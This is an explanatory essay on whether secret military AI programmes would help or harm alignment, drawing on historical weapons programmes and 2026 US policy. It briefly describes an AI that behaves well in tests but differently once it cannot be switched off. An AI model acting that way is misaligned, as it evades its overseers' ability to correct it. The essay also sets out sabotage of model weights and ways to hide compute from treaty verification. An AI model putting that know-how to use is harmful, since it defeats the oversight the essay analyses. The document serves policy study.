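# Would moving AI development into secret military programmes help or harm the odds of safe alignment?

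## What would it mean for AI to be developed in a secret military programme?

Companies build nearly all of today's most capable AI systems. The main ones in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and those in China include Alibaba and DeepSeek. These firms sell their models to the public and publish at least part of their safety testing, while governments act mostly as customers, funders and occasional testers. In a secret military programme, a state's defence or intelligence bodies would run or control development and keep it closed to the public, even if the programme's existence were known. Nationalisation, a ban on private development, a threat of sabotage from a rival state or a decision to classify the research could push development into such a programme.

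Classification legally restricts information to people who hold a security clearance and need the information for their work. In the United States it ordinarily covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so a company's model does not become classified just because it is powerful. Nuclear weapons are the exception, because the Atomic Energy Act makes bomb design information secret from the moment anyone creates it, even outside a government laboratory. Congress has not passed a comparable law for AI.

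The dispute over such a programme is about alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals and keep to the limits its makers intend, even when it could evade correction. Alignment is hard to check because a system that behaves well in tests might behave differently once nobody can switch it off. The stakes would be highest with artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system at least as good as skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work.

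People who see a benefit in secrecy worry that being first to develop advanced AI is so valuable that every developer is tempted to spend less on safety. They argue that classification would slow progress by stopping researchers from sharing ideas across laboratories. Defence institutions also plan over decades, test their weapons at length, and have less reason than companies to release products early. Slower development would leave more time for alignment.

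Their opponents reply that alignment is an unsolved scientific problem, and that outsiders find failures that insiders miss. A secret programme would prevent outside scrutiny, in which people who do not answer to the project examine its system and safety evidence. Rival states would not know how far the programme had got, so they would assume it was far advanced and speed up their own.

### Four things a programme can hide

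Much of the disagreement comes from treating different kinds of secrecy as the same. A state can hide that a programme exists, how capable its systems are, what methods it uses, or its safety record (the accidents, failed tests and warnings that show how dangerous the work is). It can hide any one of these while much of the rest is public.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, concealed its existence from the public until August 1945, although physicists had published the discovery of nuclear fission in 1939. A military can also disclose that a weapon exists but keep its full capability secret. The US Navy names its attack submarines at public ceremonies, but it gives their speed only as more than 25 knots. Methods can stay secret even when the product is public. In 1977 the US government adopted a cipher for civilian use, the Data Encryption Standard, and published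 every step of it. IBM, whose engineers had designed the cipher, consulted the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, and then withheld part of the reasoning behind the design, which was to defend against a form of attack that academics worked out only around 1990.

A military programme could be public about everything except its safety test results. Something similar happened this year at a small division of the US Commerce Department that tests new AI models, though those models belong to companies. The division's task and its budget of $10 million a year are public, but in November the Associated Press found, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), that it had stopped publishing its research. Congress had begun asking in August why the reports had stopped.

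The two sides of the dispute worry about different items on this list. Slowing a race requires hiding methods so that rivals cannot copy them. Hiding the safety record reduces scrutiny, and hiding capability is the main source of the fear that makes rivals hurry. A programme whose existence is secret provokes nobody until it leaks, but inspectors cannot visit it. In principle, then, a state could give both sides much of what they want by keeping its methods secret and publishing its accidents and failed tests.

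It is doubtful that this would work well in practice. A rival who reads that a model deceived its testers also learns what the model can do, and perhaps something about how its makers trained it. Officials also have an incentive to keep safety reports secret, because they rarely suffer for withholding a harmless one but may be prosecuted for letting a method leak.

### Secrecy, military ownership and centralisation

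Companies keep secrets without government involvement. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it left the model's size, architecture and training data out of the technical report, citing competition and safety. And militaries have often funded open work. The Pentagon's research agency funded ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and the engineers who built it shared their specifications freely.

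State projects outside the military can be even more open. In October 2026 the US Department of Energy released technical resources for scientists who use AI coding tools, including guidance on evaluating and monitoring AI agents. Anyone can download them for free and propose improvements, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Releases Genesis Agent Skills for AI-Driven Research* (2026).

A secret, state-owned programme need not be centralised, meaning concentrated in one project. American nuclear weapons design was both secret and state-owned, yet the Livermore laboratory competed with Los Alamos from 1952. Rival AI teams could likewise stay separate if their work were classified, and they could merge without classification. The argument that a single government project would end the race between companies is therefore an argument for centralisation, and it would apply equally to an open civilian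 project.

These distinctions affect who could fix a problem and how. If the problem with a secret programme were its military owner's demand for weapons, publishing its research would not fix it. Moving the programme to a civilian ministry would not fix unchecked safety claims unless the ministry let independent examiners in.

### Compared with what?

Whether a secret programme would help also depends on what would happen without it, and people who disagree about secrecy often have different alternatives in mind.

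One baseline is a race between companies under few binding rules, which is close to the present American situation. Another is a set of regulated companies that must submit to outside checks. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed a bill that would require the Energy Department to run mandatory reviews of advanced AI systems, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). OpenAI has asked for independent audits, whistleblower protection and mandatory testing of the most powerful models before release. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* attributed that request to both genuine concern and commercial interest, since mandatory reviews would favour large, well-funded firms.

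The remaining baseline is a verified moratorium, which is an agreed or legally imposed halt to developing AI beyond a stated level, with inspections that let each party check that the others are complying.

Whether a secret military programme improves the odds of safe alignment depends on what it replaces. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of ending in a misaligned AGI is 30% for a race between companies, 10% for regulated companies and 20% for a secret military programme. The programme then improves the odds if it replaces the race and worsens them if it replaces the regulated companies. Under a moratorium that holds, nobody builds AGI. A secret programme would breach the moratorium and bring back the danger it had removed, and any party that suspected such a programme would have a reason to withdraw. A moratorium that rivals are already breaking looks more like a race conducted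 in secret.

This comparison assumes that the secret programme replaces the companies' work. A ban might close the companies and leave only the state's project, but a state could also start a secret project and let the companies carry on. If both efforts reach AGI and their failures are independent, the same invented numbers give a 0.8 × 0.7, or 56 per cent, chance that both turn out well. The chance of at least one misaligned system therefore rises from 30 per cent with the companies alone to 44 per cent. A careful secret programme could avoid adding to the risk only by slowing the companies down, or by reaching AGI first and using its lead to protect against their mistakes.

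### Government involvement by late 2026

In 2026 the US government became more involved in frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, mainly by testing, buying and coordinating. These efforts are more modest in design than a new Manhattan Project, though officials sometimes describe them in language that suggests one.

The Genesis Mission is the clearest example. President Trump created it by executive order in November 2025 and put the Department of Energy in charge. It applies AI and large computers to scientific problems. According to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*, its director, Darío Gil, wants to double within a decade the productivity of the trillion dollars the country spends each year on research and development. The Department of Energy counted 297 projects in the first year, according to *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).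 They cover national security but also health, biology and space, and the teams usually keep ownership of what they invent.

A crash programme, meaning a state project with top priority and few procedural limits, would not have the Genesis Mission's funding problems. FedScoop reported in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion and industry partners $2.5 billion, partly in computing and access to models. But both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for a $1.2 billion Energy Department office for AI and quantum computing, and in late November the mission was still waiting for its 2027 appropriation. The mission also relies on private technology. MeriTalk reported in *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Explores How AI Can Accelerate Scientific Discovery* that researchers at Oak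 Ridge, one of the Manhattan Project's sites, use Google's AlphaEvolve system to improve their supercomputer software.

The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives intelligence agencies a larger role. It sets up a classified test of AI models' ability to carry out cyber operations, and the director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft set this period at 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The scheme is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using it to create a licensing requirement.

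This arrangement leaves development with the companies but gives a defence agency control of the classified test. The test covers only hacking ability and has no stated role in judging alignment. Axios reported in August, in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), that only participating companies would see the finished framework. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation founded by atomic scientists in 1945, objected to this reliance on trust, arguing in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that high-stakes AI outputs must not be accepted "entirely on the basis of institutional faith".

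Government testers provide outside scrutiny of a company's model because they do not answer to the company. The Commerce Department division had this role under 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had also signed up. The same testers would be a much weaker check on a model built by the state. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the division's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which casts doubt on how independent of the White House the division is even now.

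On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Five days earlier he had ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in most official documents, as STL.News explained in *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), so the name does not indicate how capable any system is. The Force is a coordinating committee with 120 days to report on risks, opportunities and the government's role. According to the Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, it will not operate as an AI research laboratory.

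Its membership is still informative. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* lists Clayton, who oversees the country's intelligence agencies; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and the heads of the federal consumer-protection and personnel agencies. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", which is an argument for racing. His remark is evidence against assuming that defence and intelligence bodies would slow the work down as a matter of course, though a single remark is weak evidence of how they would run a laboratory.

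Government agencies already use commercial models for classified work. Anthropic announced a version of its Claude models for classified settings in June 2025, and that summer the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The Pentagon later labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued. Running a finished commercial model on a classified network is secret use rather than secret development. The distinction becomes less clear once an agency retrains the model on its own data, because the resulting system may behave in ways that the company's published tests did not cover.

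### Could a secret AGI programme already exist?

Nobody has publicly identified a secret state programme to build AGI in the United States or China. China's visible frontier work, like America's, takes place largely in companies, although Beijing's policy of military-civil fusion, which encourages civilian firms and the armed forces to share technology, makes it harder for outsiders to distinguish civilian from military work.

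This silence is evidence against a programme only to the extent that a programme would have left traces. Let *d* be the probability that outsiders would have detected a programme if one existed. If we ignore false alarms, silence multiplies the odds that it exists by 1 − *d*. An effort to train a frontier model from scratch would need an enormous number of scarce chips, as much power as a city, and researchers whose former colleagues would notice that they had gone quiet. If *d* is 0.8 for such an effort, silence cuts the odds by 80%. For a team of fifty retraining a commercial model in an existing classified data centre, *d* might be 0.1, and silence would cut the odds by only 10%. Both values are guesses, but the larger effort would probably be easier to detect.

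Past programmes give some idea of what outsiders can notice. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb because their physicists had stopped publishing on fission. But in a country without a free press, even a large programme can stay hidden. The Soviet biological weapons organisation Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people behind a civilian front, and Western governments grasped its scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, about fifteen years after it was founded.

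The lack of public reports is therefore fair evidence that the United States has no separate, frontier-scale AGI project, and weaker evidence that China has none. It does little to rule out small classified teams in either country building on a company's existing model.

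## Do bans and threats push dangerous research into secret programmes?

A government could start a secret AI programme without outside pressure, but many people expect that attempts to stop AI development would also lead to one. A ban would close companies whose work outsiders can partly see, but states would still have reasons to want the technology. A threat to attack AI projects would give their owners a reason to hide them.

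### The argument that bans backfire

In *Accelerating AI* (2010), the law professor John McGinnis made an early version of this argument. He was answering Bill Joy, a computer scientist who had urged researchers to give up any technology that could lead to machines as capable as people. McGinnis thought nobody could verify a treaty banning such technology. Building a nuclear bomb takes a large industrial plant, and other countries had still failed to talk Iran and North Korea out of their nuclear work. He thought an AI researcher needed no more than a garage. He also argued that if the United States gave up AI, rogue states would have more reason to develop it.

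Five years later, Kaushal and Nolan added in Brookings' *Understanding Artificial Intelligence* that complying with rules would slow down law-abiding developers, so anyone who ignored the rules would gain ground. They guessed that dozens of concealed AI projects already existed. They preferred to support safe projects with public money, and suggested that, without unusual international cooperation, a new Manhattan Project might become the logical course for many countries. Their worry about hidden private projects therefore led them towards the kind of large state project that other critics fear a ban would produce.

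The AI researcher Nora Belrose made a fuller case in 2023, during a debate about pausing AI. She expected any realistic pause to leave some countries out. Illegal laboratories inside the pausing countries could use computers abroad, and the researchers who cared least about safety would move to employers outside the agreement. Governments that had not joined would invest heavily to get ahead. Enforcement would also become harder each year. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, as she assumed, a training run that needs $1.6 billion of hardware at the start of a pause would need $100 million worth ten years later.

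A ban that works well against companies could make a secret military programme cheaper to staff and equip, unless the ban also binds the state. A state can exempt its own project, hire researchers whose employers have closed, and take over those companies' idle chips. An illegal laboratory, by contrast, has to hide from its own country's police and cannot openly recruit or sell anything.

Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argued that a rule can be useful even if it doesn't stop every dangerous project. She listed valuable technologies that countries have held back for safety or ethical reasons, including human cloning, which they barely pursue even without a treaty. Chinese authorities imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. But armies have little use for human cloning, so these cases are weaker evidence about a technology that armies want.

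LessWrong's *Regulation and AI Risk* recounts Scherer's 2015 argument that governments and large corporations were becoming more prominent in AI development, which would make it easier to regulate. He was right about the trend. A small group of rule-breakers would struggle to secretly buy and run the chips that a frontier model now needs, but a state would find it easier.

### Fewer secret projects, but stronger ones

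Critics revived the argument in 2025, when Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called for a worldwide halt in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The critics said that a halt would give secret projects the lead. A defender of the proposal replied that they were confusing the probability that a secret project exists with the probability that it wins.

A moratorium should make a secret project less likely to exist, because chips and staff would be harder to get than they are today, when there are few controls. A secret project that did exist should also have less money, but it would no longer have to compete with AI companies, because they would have stopped. If the ban were weak enough for the project to gather resources anyway, it might be more likely to reach AGI first than it would be without a ban.

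The numbers below are invented and only show how these effects combine. The 30% for racing companies comes from the earlier example. For the two bans, the table assumes that half of the AGIs built by secret projects are misaligned, because the projects would be hurrying to finish before anyone caught them.

| | Secret project exists | It builds the first AGI, if it exists | Both happen | Overall chance of misaligned AGI |
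|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing companies, no ban | 50% | 4% | 2% | 30% |
| Well-enforced ban | 20% | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Weak ban | 40% | 60% | 24% | 12% |

Under the weak ban, a secret project is less likely to exist than with no ban, but twelve times as likely to build the first AGI. The overall risk still falls from 30% to 12% because the ban has ended the race between companies. Regulated companies would do slightly better, with a risk of 10% in the earlier example. But the weak ban would have the lower risk if fewer than about 42% of the successful secret projects produced a misaligned system, since 42% of 24% is about 10%.

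A critic who says that a ban would backfire therefore has to show not only that someone would cheat, but also that the cheats would be likely to succeed and likely to do worse than the developers the ban had stopped. Still, a 40% chance of cheating is plausible. If five states each had an independent 10% chance of running a secret project, the chance of at least one such project would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The table also covers only the years of the ban, and the old danger returns if researchers have not solved alignment by the time it ends.

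### The Soviet Union after the 1972 ban

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the best-known programme to have grown under a ban. In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids states to develop or stockpile biological weapons. Its military had worked on such weapons since the 1920s, and after signing, the leadership expanded the work. In 1973 and 1974 it set up Biopreparat, a civilian front that did make some vaccines and medicines but also developed weapons for the defence ministry.

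Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head before he left for the United States in 1992, estimated its staff at more than 30,000 and that of the whole Soviet effort, including army laboratories and other ministries, at about 60,000. These are one insider's estimates, and they must include many people in support jobs or civilian production. But the standard history, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012) by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, also describes a very large effort, with dozens of sites.

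The convention explains why the Soviet Union disguised its biological weapons programme better than it explains why the programme grew. Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West's, and in the early 1970s the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering could produce new weapons. Military money would also rebuild his field. He and the generals would have had these motives without a treaty, but the treaty meant that the Soviet Union could no longer admit to the work without admitting to a breach. The treaty may also have made the weapons more attractive. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969 and was destroying its stocks, so a state that secretly carried on would have had no equal.

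Many people inside the programme thought the Americans were cheating too. Alibek recalled that he and his colleagues believed President Nixon's renunciation was a trick. American intelligence may have encouraged this belief. Raymond Garthoff, a former US diplomat, reported in 2000 that the FBI had used double agents to feed Moscow false hints of a secret American programme. It is unclear how much this influenced the Soviet leadership, which had its own reasons to continue. Still, the belief was easy to hold because no inspector could disprove it. Western governments likewise suspected a breach after anthrax escaped from a military site at Sverdlovsk in 1979, but they could not force an inspection.

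The Soviet case only partly supports the argument that bans drive research underground. The ban did not create the Soviet programme, and as far as the public record shows, Britain and the United States complied with it. Such partial compliance would be little comfort in a contest over AI, because if the cautious states stop and one less cautious state continues in secret, the ban leaves development to the worst of the available developers. How much that matters depends on whether that state can reach AGI using only the resources it can hide.

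### Iraq after Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that was not yet running. Israel's government said Iraq would have used it to make plutonium for bombs. The reactor was poorly suited to that purpose because French technicians worked at the site and international inspectors had access to it.

In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used Iraqi documents and interviews with the scientists involved to study what followed. She found that before the attack Iraq had been drifting towards the option of building a bomb, without a firm decision or an organised weapons programme. Within months of the attack, Saddam Hussein committed himself to a weapons programme. He released Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist, from detention and put him to work enriching uranium in secret. Staff and funding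 increased substantially over the following decade. The programme was badly run for years, but by her account Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability by 1991.

Accounts of the case often say that the programme grew from 400 people and $400 million to 7,000 people and $10 billion. Those figures come from Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected in the 1990s and whose other claims about Iraqi weapons proved unreliable. They suggest that the programme grew, but they don't reliably measure by how much.

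Defenders of the strike say it delayed an Iraqi bomb. Iraq lost its quickest route to plutonium and had to attempt uranium enrichment, which was harder and took longer. Braut-Hegghammer agrees that the new route was slower. Saddam's intentions before the attack are also in dispute. Hal Brands and David Palkki, who worked from captured Iraqi records, argued in 2011 that he already wanted nuclear weapons in the late 1970s, as cover for a conventional war against Israel. If they are right, the attack changed Iraq's method and urgency more than its aim.

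Both accounts can be true over different periods. The strike probably reduced the chance of an Iraqi bomb in the early 1980s and raised it for the years around 1990. It also led Iraq to replace a reactor that inspectors could visit with a programme they did not know about. Iraq failed to get a bomb because it invaded Kuwait, lost the 1991 war and then had to admit inspectors with unusually wide powers, none of which Israel could have planned on.

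### Would threats of sabotage deter projects or hide them?

An influential proposal for controlling AI depends on the threat of such attacks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that any state that tries to dominate the others through superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, must expect its rivals to disable the project. Rivals have a reason to act because the state can dominate them if it keeps control of the system, and everyone is in danger if it loses control.

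The attacks would escalate in steps, starting with espionage. The next step is covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders corrupt the training data or the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) so that the finished system performs poorly. Training runs often go wrong anyway, so the victim might not notice the sabotage. After that, a state could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply. The most severe steps are bombing the data centre and threatening assets unrelated to AI.

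Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a state could protect its data centres by burying them. They estimate that underground construction would take three to five times as long as usual and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling would be difficult, insiders and hackers could still do damage, and rivals would have years in which to attack the unfinished site. These are good reasons to think few states would bury their largest data centres, but governments under threat sometimes accept such drawbacks. Iran built an enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow after years of public talk about attacks on its nuclear sites, and kept the plant secret until 2009.

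A project can also hide without moving its chips. The first rungs of the ladder are attacks on people and networks. Hendrycks and colleagues remark that a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most companies' AI projects. The obvious defence is to take researchers off those networks, require security clearances, show each person only the part of the work they need, and stop publishing. Satellites could still see the building, but outsiders would know much less about the methods, the capability of the systems and the safety record. A company could hardly protect itself against a foreign intelligence service on its own, so it would probably turn to its government's security agencies. The threat of sabotage could thus move AI development into military hands.

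Moving research into secret programmes would weaken deterrence. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which considers a regime of mutual sabotage threats a possible default, the regime would be stable only if each side could see the other's projects well enough and could sabotage them. Precedents include the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work, the cyberattacks on Iran's programme and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006 and has tested several since, so the record of sabotage is mixed even when the attacker is far stronger. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more hopeful that deterrence could slow both sides at once, but it also warns that projects might become very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage. Missile strikes would then be the only threat left, and any dispute over what a rival was building could end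 in war.

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium as unenforceable, because each side would fear the other's secret work and carry on. Secrecy also weakens their own scheme, since a state cannot sabotage a project it has not found, or aim its threats well without knowing how far the project has got. Deterrence has one advantage over a treaty: a state can act on suspicion, without proof that would convince an international body. But a state acting on suspicion would sometimes attack harmless data centres, which would give every data centre owner a reason to harden their site.

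They suggest using the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. A state that wants to avoid sabotage could let its rivals check that its data centres are only serving customers, perhaps through AI inspectors that report a verdict without revealing secrets. This would address much of the Osirak problem, because openness would protect a state from attack. Iraq had no such bargain, and Israel bombed the site that was open to inspectors. An AI version would work only if states believed that their rivals would not attack the projects they opened.

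Without that assurance, threats would probably deter the largest and most visible projects but drive the rest into tighter secrecy. A ban has a similar effect on a state that intends to break it. But a ban with inspections, unlike a threat of sabotage alone, removes part of the motive for cheating, because the inspections are meant to show members that their rivals have stopped too.

### What chips and power give away

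Biological weapons can be made in little space, and Biopreparat's fermenters looked much like those in an ordinary drug factory. The chips, electricity and cooling that a frontier AI project needs are harder to disguise, though this gets easier as the project gets smaller.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, worked out how small a data centre must be to escape outside detection. They measure computing power in H100s, Nvidia AI chips from 2022. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks too large for the building. One program that searches satellite images for data centres detected every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container.

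These limits assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that with deliberate concealment, nobody can rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though the upper end would be difficult to achieve. The supply of chips roughly limits how many could be hidden. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

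A hidden site with 10,000 H100 chips could repeat the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, in about twelve days. This assumes each chip manages a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty, building on Yudkowsky and Soares's book, that would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations. The same site would reach that limit in about three days, so the draft also bars anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s together outside monitored sites. At the same speed per chip, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the limit.

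Matching the leading AI companies is much harder than exceeding a treaty limit. xAI already had 100,000 H100s at one site in 2024, and the leading companies have built larger sites since. While companies are racing, a hidden project with 10,000 chips would fall behind unless it stole their models or started from ones they had released. Under a moratorium, the companies would stop advancing, and the same project could become the most advanced in the world. A ban could therefore make a secret project more dangerous even if it left the project with fewer resources.

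Electricity use may not reveal a secret data centre. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, and the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate that much. A navy might therefore power a hidden site without drawing on the public grid. Putting the chips under the sea is possible in principle but much harder than the alternatives, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), partly because few firms can make the pressure vessels and observers can track the ships that lay power cables.

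Splitting the work between many small sites would also help a cheat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that this decentralised training is becoming more successful and makes searches for hidden data centres less effective, although whistleblowers and records of chip sales could still expose it. Better algorithms also make cheating easier, because they reduce the number of chips needed for a given capability. If both trends continue, McGinnis's garage may describe AI more accurately than it does now, and any ban that relies on counting chips will weaken.

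A major power can run a secret project inside a known data centre more easily than it can build a secret site. Iraq did something similar at Tarmiya, a large uranium enrichment plant north of Baghdad, whose purpose Western governments understood only after the 1991 war. Satellite images can show how many chillers are on a roof, but not whether the chips below are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a military model. A ban that put inspectors inside known data centres would make such a project risky. A ban that only closed companies would leave the state free to use its own data centres this way, as would a threat of sabotage that relied only on spies and satellites, unless the spies were very good.

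## Would a secret military programme develop AI more slowly?

A secret military programme might develop AI more slowly because secrecy keeps researchers from learning what others have found, and because defence ministries buy slowly, with long budget cycles, procurement rules and reviews. A programme can have one of these problems without the other, since a large secret laboratory may employ most of the colleagues its researchers need, and a government can exempt a favoured project from the rules that delay other projects.

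### Researchers who cannot publish

Some of the people most afraid of AI would welcome all the research going underground. They think each breakthrough depends on knowing the last. Thousands of AI researchers now exchange ideas, so one laboratory's discovery can quickly become everyone's starting point. If a small team had to keep its discovery secret, only that team could attempt the next step. Many teams working in secret would then make less progress than the same people working in the open. Those who hold this view would also stop underground teams from selling services or raising money from investors. A military programme has taxpayers' money, so it would not need investors, but isolation might still slow it down.

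A simple model with invented numbers shows how much isolation could slow development. Suppose AGI is ten breakthroughs away, each breakthrough depends on the one before, and a researcher working alone would take 50 years on average to make the next one. A hundred researchers who share everything then make two breakthroughs a year and finish in about five years. If they split into ten equal cells that share nothing, each cell makes one breakthrough every five years and needs 50 years on average to make all ten. Some cells will be luckier than others, and the first to finish takes about 29 years on average.

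This calculation assumes that a group's speed rises in proportion to its size. Large groups probably waste more effort, because several people pursue the same idea. The table therefore includes a second case, in which a group needs four times as many researchers to double its speed. In both cases, a hundred researchers who share everything make two breakthroughs a year.

| How 100 researchers work | Years until the first group finishes, if speed is proportional to size | Years, if doubling speed takes four times the staff |
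|---|---|---|
| One open community | 5 | 5 |
| Four closed companies of 25 | 14 | 7 |
| Ten closed cells of 10 | 29 | 9 |
| One secret programme that shares everything internally | 5 | 5 |

Isolation slows the ten cells a great deal under the first assumption and less under the second. But a secret programme that employs all hundred researchers and lets them talk to each other is as fast as the open community, because the delay comes from dividing researchers into small groups, which a programme can avoid while still keeping the public out.

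AI companies already withhold many of their methods, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, so they resemble the four closed companies more than the open community, although staff who change jobs carry ideas with them. A state that merged rival companies into one secret laboratory might speed up the work by letting their researchers share methods. The argument that isolation slows research is much stronger for a ban that scatters researchers into small illegal groups.

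A secret programme could still divide its own staff through compartmentalisation, which limits each worker to the information needed for their own task. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought this rule made people more efficient because they kept to their own jobs. The physicist Leo Szilard complained after the war that it had delayed the bomb. Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific director of the Los Alamos laboratory, relaxed the rule there and held a regular colloquium where scientists from different divisions discussed each other's problems. The project therefore had something close to an open community internally, at least for the people designing the weapon.

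### How secret weapons programmes fared

The biodefence scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, found that work organisation and management strongly affect whether a bioweapons programme succeeds. She argued that hiding a programme worsens problems with both because it restricts the spread of knowledge. Much of that knowledge is tacit, meaning people learn it by doing the work and cannot fully write it down. A scientist may recognise a healthy cell culture without being able to explain how.

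She and a colleague interviewed former weapons scientists from the Soviet Union and the United States. In *Exploiting the Challenges to Bioweapons Development*, a review of her 2014 book, Nolan (2016) recounts that Soviet researchers had little contact with other scientists, even inside their own laboratories. KGB officers watched them and reported on their progress. Some researchers falsified results, and others followed orders to do work they knew would fail. In selected cases, the government let scientists communicate more openly to push through an innovation or raise production, and success rates improved.

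That comparison is good evidence for the isolation argument because the country and programme stayed the same while the restrictions changed. It isn't conclusive, since the favoured projects may also have received more money or better staff. The American programme had similar trouble in its early years, when its managers classified too much. It later allowed scientists to consult university researchers.

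Development times are harder to interpret. In *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an interview on the Hear This Idea podcast, she estimated that staff at Vector, a Soviet virus laboratory founded in the 1970s, needed about five years to learn weapons work. They were already expert virologists, and weapons scientists from another Soviet laboratory trained them. Veterans of the American programme told her they had needed about two decades. The more open American programme was therefore slower by this measure, probably because its scientists had started with nobody to teach them.

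Isolation also did not stop the Soviet Union from building a huge arsenal. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, cite a report that it produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria after signing the 1972 ban. Its science was not always backward either. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Soviet scientists used genetic engineering to combine material from different species, while other countries' programmes had relied on traditional methods. The Soviet programme also appears to have benefited from material declassified in the 1970s.

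The argument that isolation would slow a secret programme is weaker if outside research stays open, because the programme's researchers can still read what everyone else publishes. They would lose the chance to have outsiders improve on their discoveries, but they would be fully isolated only if everyone else stopped publishing too, as might happen under a worldwide ban.

AI researchers probably lose less from isolation than biologists do, because they can copy code exactly and a model behaves much the same in any data centre. Large training runs do depend on tacit skill, such as recognising early that a run is going wrong, but a state could acquire that skill by hiring people who have it, as Vector did.

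In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, the political scientist Jacques Hymans compared 17 projects in which a government had decided to build a nuclear bomb. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that began later had succeeded by the time he wrote, taking about 17 years on average. He warns that every list of such projects is unreliable, because states still conceal much of what they did, but other lists show the same trend.

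The early nuclear projects were secret too, so secrecy cannot explain why later ones took longer. The United States took three years to build a bomb after deciding to in 1942, and the Soviet Union took four from 1945, with help from spies inside the Manhattan Project. Hymans, in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, credits the early successes to leaders who let scientists and engineers control their own work. Later projects mostly began in countries where the ruler could easily overrule the experts. He argues that international controls were not the main cause of the slowdown, because it began long before the early 1990s and the controls were weak until then.

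China and Iraq both support Hymans's argument, though they seem at first to contradict it. China was poor and in political turmoil, yet it tested a bomb nine years after starting. Hymans attributes this to Nie Rongzhen, the general in charge, who valued expertise above political loyalty and described himself as a servant of the experts. Iraq spent about a billion dollars over nearly a decade and made only tiny amounts of enriched uranium. Hymans blames Saddam Hussein's distrustful and domineering management. He denies that Iraq was close to a bomb in 1991, although Braut-Hegghammer put the country on the threshold of a nuclear capability.

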